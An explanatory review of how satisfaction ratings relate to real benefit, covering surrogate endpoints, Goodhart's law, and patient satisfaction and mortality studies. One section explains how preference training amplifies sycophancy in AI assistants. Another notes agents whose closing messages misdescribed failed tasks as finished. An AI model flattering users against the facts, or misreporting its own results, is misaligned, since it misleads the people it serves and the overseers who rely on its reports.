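# Checking satisfaction scores against behaviour and objective outcomes

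## What a satisfaction score is and what it can be checked against

A satisfaction report is what a person says about how good something was for them, such as a star rating, a thumbs-up or a survey answer. Between 1939 and 1945, a programme in Massachusetts gave boys counselling, tutoring and summer camps to keep them out of crime. Thirty years later, the men's own accounts suggested it had helped. But McCord (1978), in *A thirty-year follow-up of treatment effects*, compared them with similar boys who had not taken part and found that the counselled men had done worse on crime, illness, early death and work.

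Hospitals, universities, banks and technology companies average such reports into a score, and many then try to raise it. They usually hope to raise benefit, which here means how much better off a person is than they would have been without the thing they rated, by whatever standard a study states. For medicines, the US Food and Drug Administration's *Patient-Focused Drug Development Glossary* sets the standard as a positive effect on how someone "feels, functions, or survives". People seldom get to see both sides of this comparison. A man in Massachusetts knew whether he had liked his counsellor, but he could not see the life he would have led without one.

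Organisations still rely on reports because a question at the end of a visit costs almost nothing and brings an answer the same day. Asking also respects the person's own view, and the FDA glossary notes that only the patient can report pain or nausea. A report of pain is different from a report of satisfaction with the doctor, though, and a patient in severe pain can still be very satisfied. Medical researchers use proxies, measures that stand in for the outcome they care about, for similar reasons. According to *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients*, proxies cost less and show changes sooner. One analysis cited there covered 626 randomised trials. About 17% used a proxy as their main outcome, and only a third of those discussed whether it was valid.

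A satisfaction score depends partly on small choices about how to calculate it. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of people who use AI chat assistants, subtracts the percentage who are dissatisfied from the percentage who are extremely satisfied, so people who are only satisfied count toward neither. Google's Gemini scored −4.5% and Meta's Llama scored −19.0%.

The wording of the question also matters, because ratings of satisfaction, confidence, usefulness and speed can move in different directions. *From Task Success to Productive Success* (Imai, İnan and Alikhani, 2026) studied people working with AI on four kinds of task. It scored the finished work against a rubric and measured effort by how much text the user had to write and read. Among sessions of equal quality, satisfaction fell as effort rose (a correlation of −0.24, on a scale from −1 to 1), while confidence rose with effort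 (+0.41). Ratings of speed hardly changed with effort. The satisfaction ratings came from 184 sessions of trip planning, table analysis and literature review, and the confidence ratings from 42 sessions of chart-making, so some of the contrast may come from the tasks. Perceived speed can also be wrong. The same paper cites an experiment in which experienced programmers worked 19% slower with AI but believed they were 20% faster.

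### Five outcome checks

An outcome check is any second measure that can test a satisfaction report. The most similar to the original rating is the regret report, a person's later statement that they wish they had chosen or acted differently. It can reflect consequences that appeared after the rating, so the researcher has to wait for them, perhaps a week for an online purchase and years for an operation or a pension. But it is still an opinion from the same person, who still cannot see how the alternative would have turned out. The Massachusetts men thought well of the programme when they looked back thirty years later, so asking them about regret would probably not have revealed a problem.

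Later choice means whether people return, renew, switch or cancel. It can be observed without asking them anything, and the evidence starts to come in within days or weeks, though with an annual contract a decision may not show for a year. But behaviour has many causes: people come back out of habit or because leaving is a nuisance, and a patient may not return because they have been cured.

Task success is quicker still to check. It records whether the job got done by a stated standard (the program passes its tests, the refund reaches the account), often within minutes. The standard, though, can be narrower than what the person wanted. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tests chat assistants on simulated users, software that plays customers with set habits and needs. One of these users doubts itself and wants questionable facts checked against the order record. Assistants earned their highest average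 task score with this user, 78.7, and their lowest average score for meeting its needs, 37.1. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a similar test of AI agents that operate a computer, some failed tasks looked finished because the agent's closing message misdescribed the result. Task success also leaves out the user's effort. Imai and colleagues found trip-planning sessions in the same top band of quality that differed seventyfold in effort.

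A hard outcome is a result that anyone can record without asking the person's opinion, such as survival, an exam mark or an investment return net of fees. An exam mark takes a term to obtain, but survival can take decades to measure. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) reports that in one type of early breast cancer, about 13 years pass before a fifth of the patients have died. Because deaths are slow and fairly rare, studies often miss real effects, so a trial that finds no difference in deaths has not shown that there is none. The simulated cancer-screening trials in *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* had only a 37% chance of detecting an effect on cancer deaths, compared with 76% for an effect on the number of advanced cancers.

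Expert judgement is a rating of quality by people with training in the field, ideally without knowing who or what produced the work. It takes days or weeks. But experts can judge only what they can observe, and according to the FDA glossary, a clinician's rating cannot directly assess a symptom known only to the patient. The best check depends on the task. Imai and colleagues suggest automatic tests for computer code, experts for medicine and mental health, where laypeople struggle to spot errors, and users' own ratings for services that aim only to give users what they asked for.

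### Terms of study design

Suppose that patients who rate their doctor highly live longer. Their doctors may be better, or healthier people may both give higher ratings and live longer. In the second case health is a confounder, meaning a third factor that affects both of the things being compared. Researchers can adjust for the confounders they have measured, but there may be others.

Randomisation deals with both sorts, because chance decides who gets the treatment. In the Massachusetts trial, psychologists matched the boys in pairs on 142 characteristics, from physical health to their father's occupation, and a coin toss decided which boy in each pair joined the programme. The other boys formed the control group, which shows what would have happened without the programme, and received no special services. An active control group instead gets a similar experience without the supposed active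 ingredient, and a sham control group gets an imitation that looks and feels real. Blinding means keeping participants or assessors from knowing who got the real treatment.

Chance still leaves some difference between any two groups, so researchers give a confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data. If a study were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 of its 95% intervals would contain the true value. *Consideration of Some Effects of a Counseling Program* (McCord, 1981) reported that, thirty years on, 42% of the counselled Massachusetts men and 32% of the controls had been convicted of a serious crime, died before 35, or been diagnosed with alcoholism or severe mental illness. *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) returned to the death records 72 years after the programme ended. The counselled men were 1.05 times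 as likely to have died, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.11. A ratio of 1 means no difference, so the data fit anything from 1% fewer deaths to 11% more. Only 32 of the men had died before the age of 40, and for these early deaths the ratio was 1.15 with an interval from 0.55 to 2.43, so the data fit anything from nearly half the risk to more than double.

Welsh and colleagues concluded that the earlier harm to survival had not persisted into old age. That is fair, but by then 88% of all the men had died, and two groups in which nearly everyone has died cannot differ much in the number of deaths. Results on a hard outcome therefore depend a good deal on when it is measured. Welsh and colleagues looked only at mortality, so their study does not change McCord's findings on crime and alcoholism.

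### Three questions

People who defend or attack satisfaction scores are often answering different questions. One is whether satisfied people do better than dissatisfied ones. Another is whether the hospital, adviser or app with the higher score is the better one. A third is whether benefit also rises when an organisation does something that raises its score.

Studies of people's satisfaction ratings disagree, even when the services are quite similar. In *GAUGE* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate AI agents that carry out tasks for customers, a panel of three people rated each of 150 conversations. Their satisfaction ratings had no reliable relation to whether the agent had completed the task, and 57.5% of the highly rated conversations had ended in failure. Their ratings of tone, clarity, helpfulness and willingness to return had no reliable relation to completion either. All five ratings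 moved closely together, as if the panel were recording a single impression of how well the conversation had gone. But in *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026), which covers about 5,000 rated conversations with assistants for cooking and home repairs, the people who finished their task gave the highest ratings. Part of the disagreement may come from who did the rating. The customer-service panel read transcripts, whereas the cooking and repair users knew how their own tasks had turned out. When outside annotators rated the cooking and repair conversations, they agreed well with one another (a correlation of 0.70) but poorly with the users (0.24).

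Satisfaction scores can be more useful for comparing providers, because averages smooth out individual moods. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) compares AI voice systems and finds that those that got further with their tasks also tended to please users more, with a correlation of 0.87. There were exceptions, such as a system that completed 64.1% of the steps and was rated 4.27 out of 6, while another completed 61.2% and was rated 4.43. The ratings would still be a reasonable guide for choosing between systems. Hospitals and schools are harder to compare because they serve different people, and one with easy cases may get both good ratings and good outcomes.

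Neither answer settles the policy question, which is the only one that tests a plan to raise scores. The clearest demonstration comes from cancer research. Some breast cancer patients receive drugs before surgery, and in some of them the tumour has vanished by the time the surgeon operates. Buyse and colleagues review a pooled analysis of 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients. Patients whose tumour had vanished suffered setbacks such as recurrence or death at 0.44 times the rate of the others (interval 0.39 to 0.51), a very strong relation between persons. But across the trials, a treatment's effect on vanished tumours accounted for only about 3% of the variation in its effect on setbacks (interval 0 to 25%), so making more tumours vanish was a poor guide to whether a treatment would prevent more setbacks.

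Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why this can happen, and each has a counterpart outside medicine. Patients with milder disease do well on both measures whatever drug they get, which is confounding. A treatment can also affect survival by a route that bypasses the marker, such as a toxic side effect. And doctors who see a bad marker may respond with stronger treatment, which closes the survival gap that the marker had predicted. In the worst case, the marker improves and people are harmed. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that reduced irregular heart rhythms, which are associated with cardiac death, but increased cardiac deaths.

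Other markers do predict the outcome they stand in for. For patients with early HER2-positive breast cancer, Buyse and colleagues found that a treatment's effect on disease-free survival accounted for 85% of the variation in its effect on overall survival, so researchers can reasonably use the earlier measure and get results years sooner. A marker can become less reliable over time, however. In advanced bowel cancer, the corresponding figure for an early marker was 98% when there were few further treatments to try, and 46% in a later set of trials, after more had become available.

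An organisation that wanted the same assurance about its satisfaction score would need several randomised changes to its service, with the effect of each on both the score and the benefit. Few have these. Even one experiment, though, can show the score and the benefit moving in opposite directions. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) had 297 workers write briefs with an AI assistant. A random half used a version that first made them spell out their goals and break the task into parts. This group wrote slightly better briefs, by 0.09 points on a four-point scale (interval 0.02 to 0.16), but rated the AI less helpful, by 0.34 points on a five-point scale (interval 0.17 to 0.51). A manager choosing between the versions by rating would have dropped the one that produced better briefs. Three days later,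 the workers who had used that version also had about five times the odds of remembering what they had written about, but only 159 people answered the follow-up and the estimate is very imprecise (interval 1.2 to 21).

### How ratings train an AI assistant

Makers of AI assistants raise scores more directly than anyone else, because they can train the assistant on the ratings. Training usually has three stages. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of writing, then learns from example questions with good answers. In the last stage, preference training, raters pick which of two answers to the same question they prefer, and the model learns from their choices.

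Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the mathematics of a common form of this last stage. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sycophancy is the tendency to endorse what the user already believes, even when it is false.) Developers fit a preference model, which gives every answer a number so that the gap between two numbers predicts how often raters will choose one over the other. In the most widely used version,

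probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If answers A and B have equal scores, raters choose each half the time. If A scores one point higher, they choose it about 73% of the time. Developers then train the assistant to give high-scoring answers more often. In the idealised case, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β × score), where β is the strength of the training.

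Suppose that a user has a fact wrong, that the assistant is equally likely to agree or to correct them, and that raters like agreement enough to give it a one-point lead. With β at 1, the assistant agrees 73% of the time. With β at 3, it agrees 95% of the time. This can happen without anyone intending it, even if raters only lean towards the pleasanter answer. Training can only amplify a tendency the assistant already has, so an assistant that initially agreed with the mistake 1% of the time would still do so less than 3% of the time with β at 1. In their computations, Shapira and colleagues found that preference models often scored agreement above correction, and that the assistant's behaviour drifted as a result in every set-up they tried.

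Researchers disagree about how much of the flattery in actual assistants comes from this route. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) ran three tests of sycophancy on three open models, using the copies their developers had released after each stage of training. Before preference training began, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after it. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The big increase often came from training on example answers. At that stage, one model went from 41% to 77% on a test of how far a model protects the user's self-image. The three models are small, and their developers used methods that learn directly from pairs of answers, without a separate preference model, so the result may not carry over to the large commercial assistants. For these three, cleaning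 up only the ratings would have left most of the flattery in place.

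## How a score can rise while benefit falls

Flattery can raise an assistant's ratings without helping the user, and a comfortable waiting room can do the same for a clinic. A simple model separates the two parts of a rating:

S = B + A

Here the score S is the sum of the benefit B, measured in the same points, and the appeal A, which is everything that raises the rating without making the person better off. Suppose that version 1 of an app has B = 5 and A = 2, so it scores 7. Its makers replace it with version 2, which has B = 4 and A = 4, so it scores 8. The users are one point worse off, but the makers see only that the score has risen by one point. This happens whenever a change reduces benefit and increases appeal by a larger amount. A score can also fall while benefit rises. In the brief-writing experiment by Kewenig and colleagues, the version that made workers plan first probably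 added a little benefit and lost a good deal of appeal.

### Choosing the highest scorer

An organisation can end up with a lot of appeal and little benefit just by picking whatever scores best. Suppose there are 100 candidates, such as draft versions of the app, and each one's score is its benefit plus its appeal. Benefit has a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 1, appeal has a standard deviation of 2, and the two are unrelated. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the variances of unrelated quantities add up, so the score has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5 and a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24. Its correlation with benefit is 1 ÷ 2.24, or about 0.45.

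Benefit accounts for one of the five units of variance in the score. If benefit and appeal both follow a bell curve, then on average a fifth of any lead in the score is benefit, so a candidate that scores 5 points above average should be about 1 point above average in benefit and 4 in appeal. The top scorer of the 100 will lead the average by about 5.6 points, of which 1.1 are benefit. The score is still useful, since a random pick would gain nothing on average and a perfect judge of benefit would gain 2.5. But if one candidate beats another by only one point, as version 2 beat version 1, there is a 44% chance that the higher scorer has the lower benefit.

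The score also predicts benefit less well among high-scoring candidates. Its correlation with benefit is 0.45 among all candidates, 0.20 among the top tenth and 0.15 among the top hundredth. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove that for bell curves this correlation shrinks towards zero as the required score rises. They call the effect benign if the expected benefit still grows, as it does here.

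It stops being benign when benefit and appeal pull in opposite directions, as when a correction helps a user and annoys them. Let a be the variance of benefit, b the variance of appeal and c their covariance, which is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. The share of a lead that is benefit, on average, is then

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

With a = 1, b = 4 and c = 0, the share is one fifth. If benefit and appeal correlate at −0.5, c is −1 and the share is zero, so the winner's benefit is on average no higher than the rest. At a correlation of −0.8, the share is −1/3, and a candidate that scores 3 points above average should be 1 point below average in benefit.

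Bell curves also make extreme values very rare, but extreme values of appeal may be more common. Suppose one candidate in 100 uses a trick that adds 20 points of appeal and no benefit. A search through 1,000 candidates will almost certainly pick one of the ten or so that use it, and the winner's expected benefit is about 0.7 points above average, instead of the 1.4 it would be if none used the trick. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the result depends on how common such extreme errors are. Where they are common enough, pushing the measure further can fail to help the real goal, or can harm it. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a harmful case, in which large errors go with small benefits and the expected benefit falls towards zero as the required score rises.

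### Adding a check

Now suppose that the organisation has an outcome check, C = B + E, where E is the check's own error and has a standard deviation of 1. If E has nothing to do with benefit or appeal, the check alone correlates with benefit at 1 ÷ √2, or 0.71. The best combination weights each measure by one over the variance of its error, which is 1/4 for the score and 1 for the check. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8:

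0.2S + 0.8C = B + 0.2A + 0.8E

The error in this index has a variance of 0.2² × 4 + 0.8² × 1 = 0.8, which brings the index's total variance to 1.8. Its correlation with benefit is 1 ÷ √1.8, or 0.75, and benefit now makes up 56% of a winner's lead. Most of the improvement comes from the check, which has a correlation of 0.71 by itself. Adding the satisfaction score raises that only to 0.75. The weights also matter, because a plain average of the two measures has a correlation of only 0.67, lower than the check alone.

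The calculation relies on E and A being unrelated. If users and expert raters both score an answer higher because it reads fluently, fluency inflates both measures, and agreement between them is weaker evidence of benefit.

| Correlation between E and A | Index with weights 0.2 and 0.8 | Index with the best weights | Best weight on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
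| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.73 | −0.25 |

The two middle columns give the correlation with benefit. At an overlap of 0.5, the satisfaction score adds nothing to the check, and an organisation that kept the old weights would do better to drop it. Above 0.5, the best weight on the score is negative, because a high score is mainly a sign that fluency has inflated the check too. Few organisations could use this result, because they would need to know the overlap, which they cannot measure without knowing the benefit.

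Chance can also give two measures a shared error. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities, describes this problem in platform experiments. Platforms test changes on random groups of users, and if one group happens to get keener users, both its early and its late results look good. When researchers shuffle the group labels, so that no real effect can exist, they still find strong relationships between the two results across experiments. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random into halves and take the early result from one half and the late result from the other.

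### Goodhart's law

This arithmetic assumes that the relationship between benefit and appeal stays the same once people act on the score. In the early 1970s, central banks began setting money supply targets to control inflation, and each chose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. As the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018), many of these relationships had broken down by 1975. The oil shock and high inflation could explain some of that, but the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had picked as targets. At a conference in Sydney, he joked that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities put pressure on it "for control purposes". The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is Marilyn Strathern's from 1997.

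*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four mechanisms. The regressional kind is the selection effect worked out above, in which picking high scores also picks high errors. It affects every imperfect measure, but it is predictable. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and calls this kind the easiest to beat because the chooser can work out how much of a score advantage to discount.

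In the extremal kind, the score moves into a range where nobody has observed how it relates to benefit. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that a rule relating wind speed to height fails above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. Similarly, a doctor may learn something useful by chatting with a patient for three minutes, but chatting for the whole appointment leaves no time for an examination.

The causal kind arises when the organisation raises the score without increasing benefit, like a teacher who alters the grades. One participant in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe gave a less obvious example. A platform finds that people who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60, so it sends everyone a notification every 7 days. More people turn up on day 7, but the earlier pattern probably arose because people who liked the platform kept using it, and the notification does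 not change how much they like it.

The adversarial kind involves other people with their own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, that a reward for dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. Staff whose pay depends on ratings might ask only happy customers for a rating. Of the four kinds, only the regressional kind can be estimated from old data alone, because the other three change the process that produced the data.

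Such breakdowns may be uncommon in routine use. Most of the workshop's participants thought that early and late effects on a platform seldom have opposite signs. In 200 Netflix experiments, launch decisions based on two weeks of data would have matched those based on two months of data 95% of the time. However, this compares the platform's own measures at two dates, and two months is short enough that an appeal effect lasting that long would go unnoticed. In one exception, the search engine Bing deliberately made its results worse. Users put more effort into rephrasing their searches, which could look like greater use, and then gradually came back less often.

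### When a proxy can stand in for an outcome

Medical researchers, who call their proxies surrogate endpoints, met the causal problem early. Prentice (1989) proposed a strict criterion in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*. The surrogate must predict the outcome, and once a patient's surrogate results are known, knowing which treatment the patient received must not improve the prediction. The treatment's effect on the surrogate then accounts for all of its effect on the outcome.

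The app from the start of this section fails this test because the same rating means a different benefit in each version. Suppose version 1's appeal adds 2 points to every user's rating and version 2's adds 4, while benefit varies between users. A user who rates version 1 a 7 has a benefit of 5, but a user who rates version 2 a 7 has a benefit of only 3. An analyst would need to know the version as well as the rating to work out the benefit.

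Prentice stresses that a marker is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may be a good marker for comparing blood-pressure drugs but a poor one for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a hospital's satisfaction score might track benefit when the hospital speeds up pain relief but not when it redecorates the wards.

The criterion is hard to meet. Prentice considers judging a breast screening programme by the number of advanced cancers, before data on deaths are available. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that the cancers left out rarely kill, but narrow enough that screened and unscreened women diagnosed with advanced cancer face the same risk of death. These requirements conflict. He also cites a large heart-disease trial in which the treated group improved on blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol without the expected difference in deaths.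 He was "somewhat pessimistic" about using such substitute measures at all.

Later, *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* called the standard probably unrealistic, and Molenberghs (2002) noted that it is difficult to verify. To meet it, a study has to show that the treatment has no remaining effect, and failing to find one is not enough. The comparison across trials that Buyse and colleagues used on vanished tumours addresses an easier question.

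### The surrogate index

The weights of 0.2 and 0.8 came from knowing how large the errors were. Organisations do not know this, but they can estimate weights from people whose late results have already come in. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, do so in three steps:

1. In existing records, they fit a formula that predicts the late result from several early measures and people's background characteristics.
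2. They apply the formula to everyone in a new experiment whose late results are not yet available.
3. They compare the average prediction in the treated group with the average in the control group.

If the formula is a simple weighted sum, the estimated late effect is each early effect multiplied by its weight, all added together.

The method needs three assumptions. The new experiment must have no hidden confounders, which randomisation ensures. The treatment must affect the late result only through the early measures, which is Prentice's criterion applied to several markers at once. People with the same early measures and background must have the same average late result in the old records as in the new experiment. The method's own data cannot be used to check whether all three assumptions hold, because the data include nobody with both a known treatment and a known late result.

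Forecasting sales from clicks on an advert carries this danger. If the old records cover informative adverts, people who click often buy, and the formula learns to predict sales from clicks. A clickbait advert then draws clicks from people with no interest in the product, so the formula forecasts too many sales. Athey and colleagues suggest adding the time spent on the seller's website, which serves as the check C. This will probably reduce the error but not remove it.

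Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, with 4,405 people in the treated group and 1,040 controls. Over nine years, the programme had raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set Riverside's later results aside and fitted the index on 13,725 people from three other places in California. Using a year and a half of data on work, earnings and welfare, they estimated the nine-year effect at 6.1 points. Assuming that the average effect over that year and a half would continue gave 11.7 points, which was too high because the real effect faded. An index built on only the first three months gave 1.1 points.

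The method succeeded partly because early employment is closely related to later employment. But when Athey and colleagues brought back the data they had set aside, the comparability assumption failed a statistical test, although the gap was only about one percentage point. Without the assumption that the treatment works only through the early measures, the data were consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points.

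In a similar business example from *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from the index were indistinguishable from the real effects on 18-month revenue after the first month. Choosing whom to target directly from the first few months' revenue did not detectably beat existing practice. Revenue measures what the firm gains from its customers, and an index trained on revenue or renewals forecasts those. To forecast benefit, it needs records in which someone measured benefit.

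Many participants in the workshop doubted that the assumptions hold on their platforms. People with more free time use a service more both now and later, so the records overstate how much early use causes later use. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a different method for cases with hidden causes like this. Sigerson and colleagues still recommend running at least a few long experiments to test any index. In a 21-month experiment with adverts on Pandora, a music service, methods that relied on observational data often misjudged the long-term effect and sometimes got its direction wrong.

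## Patient satisfaction, treatment and survival

Research on patient satisfaction relies mostly on observational records, the kind of data that often misjudged the long-term effect in the Pandora experiment. Researchers can link existing health surveys and death registers without running a trial. In the best-known attempt, *The Cost of Satisfaction*, Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012) reported that the most satisfied patients were the most likely to die.

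The researchers used a US survey that follows a representative sample of people for two years, and selected 51,946 adults who had recently seen a doctor. Four questions asked how often doctors had listened carefully, explained things clearly, shown respect and spent enough time. A fifth asked for a rating of all the person's health care from 0 to 10. The researchers averaged each person's five answers and sorted people into quartiles from least to most satisfied. Many researchers would call the first four questions measures of patient experience, because they ask what happened, not how pleased the patient was, but studies often treat the two as the same.

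The researchers then compared the top and bottom quartiles, adjusting for age, income, insurance, smoking, illness, self-rated health and the previous year's use of care. In the following year, the most satisfied patients had 1.12 times the odds of a hospital admission (interval 1.02 to 1.23) and cost 8.8% more (interval 1.6% to 16.6%) than the least satisfied. They made slightly fewer emergency visits, but the difference was borderline. The researchers also had death records for 36,428 of the adults, covering 3.9 years on average, in which 1,396 people died. The most satisfied patients died at 1.26 times the rate of the least satisfied (hazard ratio interval 1.05 to 1.53). Since 3.8% of the sample died, that is roughly one extra death for every 100 people over four years. The two middle quartiles had hazard ratios of 1.08 and 1.02, neither clearly different from 1, so the risk did not rise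 steadily with satisfaction.

Fenton and colleagues suspected overtreatment. Patients often ask for tests or drugs that would do them little good, doctors often agree, and patients who get what they ask for tend to be more satisfied. But every unnecessary drug or procedure carries some risk. In the simple model, S = B + A, granting such a request raises appeal and may lower benefit. The researchers cited evidence that doctors whose pay depended more on satisfaction were more likely to order advanced scans for new back pain. But their own data did not show who had asked for what, or whether the extra care was unnecessary, so overtreatment was a conjecture.

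### Does unnecessary care earn better ratings?

In *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings*, Sanghavi, McWilliams and colleagues (2021) tested whether patients' ratings of their care were related to exposure to unnecessary care. They used insurance claims from Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, to count eight services that seldom help, such as prostate cancer blood tests for men of 75 or over and early scans for ordinary back pain. From these counts they measured unnecessary care among the patients of each of 100,743 primary care clinicians.

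The ratings came from a separate survey that included almost none of the same patients. In the 2012 study, each patient supplied both the rating and the outcome, so a patient's traits could affect both. For example, someone who values medical care highly may see doctors more often, receive more unnecessary tests and think well of doctors. Using different patients for the two measures removes most of this problem, although patients may still choose doctors who suit them.

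Clinicians whose patients received the least unnecessary care averaged 9.16 out of 10 for overall care, and those whose patients received the most averaged 9.13. Ratings of the doctor and of access to care also differed little. The one clear difference was in punctuality, which the patients who received the most unnecessary care rated 0.45 points lower. Sanghavi and colleagues suggest that overstretched practices may order a test when a careful conversation would take too long.

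Members of the 2012 team did later find lower satisfaction among patients whose requests a clinician had denied. But a doctor who often refuses may explain the reasons well enough to keep patients' goodwill, and few patients can judge whether a scan was worthwhile. Sanghavi and colleagues did not study deaths, but their result makes overtreatment a less likely explanation for the higher death rate among satisfied patients, which still needs another explanation.

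### Were the satisfied patients sicker?

A seriously ill patient may depend on a doctor, receive a lot of attention, give a high rating and then die of the illness. Fenton and colleagues had considered this, and when they left out patients with poor self-rated health and three or more chronic diseases, the hazard ratio rose to 1.44 (interval 1.10 to 1.88). In *Satisfied to Death*, a letter to the same journal, Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012) suggested that the result might still be spurious and listed several methodological reasons why satisfied patients could have more admissions, higher costs and more deaths.

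Xu, Buta and colleagues (2015), in *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*, reanalysed the same survey years, separating deaths that good medical care might have prevented from deaths that it could not. Satisfaction had a statistically significant link only with deaths that care could not have prevented. This suggests that the result reflects differences between patients rather than doctors' decisions, since one might expect doctors' decisions to affect the preventable deaths. The evidence is not strong, because splitting the deaths leaves fewer in each group, which makes the estimates less precise, and a death from unnecessary treatment might fall into either group.

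Xu and colleagues also found that more than half the patients had moved to a different satisfaction quartile within a year. About three quarters would have moved if ratings were random, so a rating does carry information, but it is a poor predictor of how someone will feel about their care several years later. Of the five questions, only the one about time spent with the patient was significantly linked with mortality by itself. Very ill people probably get longer appointments, which could produce that link without any harm from treatment.

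### How adjusting for health changed the answer

The original team returned to the question with a larger sample. In *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample*, Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues (2019) studied 92,952 adults surveyed between 2000 and 2015. They counted only the 907 deaths that occurred during participants' two years in the survey, which left less time for opinions to change. The sample includes the survey years used in the first study, so this study extends the first and is not an independent test of it.

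When the researchers adjusted only for social factors such as age, sex, income and education, the most satisfied patients' odds of dying were 0.91 times those of the least satisfied (interval 0.73 to 1.14), not a detectable difference. They then also adjusted for people's ratings of their own health and their scores on a physical and mental health questionnaire. The odds ratios now rose with satisfaction, from 1.28 in the second quartile to 1.43 in the third and 1.57 in the top one (interval 1.25 to 1.98). Adding smoking, chronic conditions, prescriptions and hospital stays barely changed the top quartile's ratio, which was 1.59. Deaths were rare enough that the odds ratios are close to risk ratios.

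These figures are for men and women together. In a further analysis, the link appeared only among women. Jerant and colleagues had not predicted this and had also looked for differences by age, race, education, income, self-rated health and period, so the difference between men and women could be due to chance. They advise caution about it.

The researchers saw the three rounds as an answer to critics who thought the first study had adjusted too little for illness, because the link appeared only when they adjusted for health. But the same person reports both satisfaction and self-rated health, and adjusting for one report while studying the other can create a link as well as remove one.

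Comparing patients of similar health can remove a misleading link between satisfaction and survival. Suppose there are 2,000 well people and 2,000 ill people, and 1% of the well and 3% of the ill die, whatever their doctor does. Well people have less to complain about, so 1,500 of them are satisfied, but only 500 of the ill are. Then 30 of the 2,000 satisfied patients die, compared with 50 of the 2,000 dissatisfied patients, so satisfaction seems to protect people. If the analyst compares well people with well people and ill with ill, the difference correctly disappears.

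Now suppose some people rate everything generously and others rate everything strictly. Generous raters report being satisfied with their doctor, and they describe their health as better than a strict rater in the same health would. Generosity is unrelated to real health, and again the doctor has no effect on who dies.

| Patients (1,000 of each) | How they describe their health | Satisfied? | Deaths |
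|---|---|---|---|
| Well and generous | Excellent | Yes | 10 |
| Well and strict | Good | No | 10 |
| Ill and generous | Good | Yes | 30 |
| Ill and strict | Poor | No | 30 |

Forty of the 2,000 satisfied patients die, as do 40 of the 2,000 dissatisfied patients, so satisfaction and death are not linked here. An analyst who adjusts for self-rated health compares patients who rate their health the same way, which is possible here only among those who rate it as good. In that group, the satisfied patients are the ill ones, and they die at three times the rate of the dissatisfied patients.

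Jerant and colleagues' data partly fit this explanation. The most satisfied patients were about four years older on average than the others, yet 25.5% of them called their health excellent, compared with 17.0% of the others. They also had better mental health scores. They may have been healthier, or they may have answered every question more generously. If they were sicker than they said, however, the third round of adjustment should have accounted for some of the hidden illness, because hospital stays and prescriptions depend less on a person's mood. The odds did not fall, which is evidence against generous answering as the whole explanation. The evidence is not decisive, because the added measures were crude. For example, the number of chronic conditions hardly predicted death once the other variables were in the calculation.

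Adjusting for self-rated health can also hide a benefit of good care. If a good doctor improves a patient's health before the survey, the patient reports better health and higher satisfaction, so comparing patients with equal health leaves out part of what the doctor achieved. The survey's designers recommend this adjustment to make comparisons between clinicians fairer, not to estimate how satisfaction relates to death. Replacing the self-reports with blood tests or clinical examinations would separate these explanations better than keeping them and adding more variables.

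### Reviews of the wider evidence

Most other studies have found the opposite. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* (Trinh, Fortier and Kain, 2019) cites a review of 55 studies by Cathal Doyle and colleagues, in which 77% showed better safety or effectiveness where patients were more positive, 22% showed no link and fewer than 1% showed a negative one. One study out of 55 would be nearly 2%, so the percentages probably count separate results, several of which can come from the same study. Such a tally also ignores the size of each link and counts weak studies the same as strong ones. If most of the studies share a confounder, such as healthier patients being easier to please, that confounder will make their results agree.

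In *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality* (2014), Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues also reviewed the evidence and found that better patient experiences were associated with closer adherence to recommended treatment, better clinical outcomes, safer hospitals and less use of care. Anhang Price and Elliott also worked on the 2015 reanalysis with Xu, so some of the same researchers made both the case against the 2012 result and the case for experience surveys.

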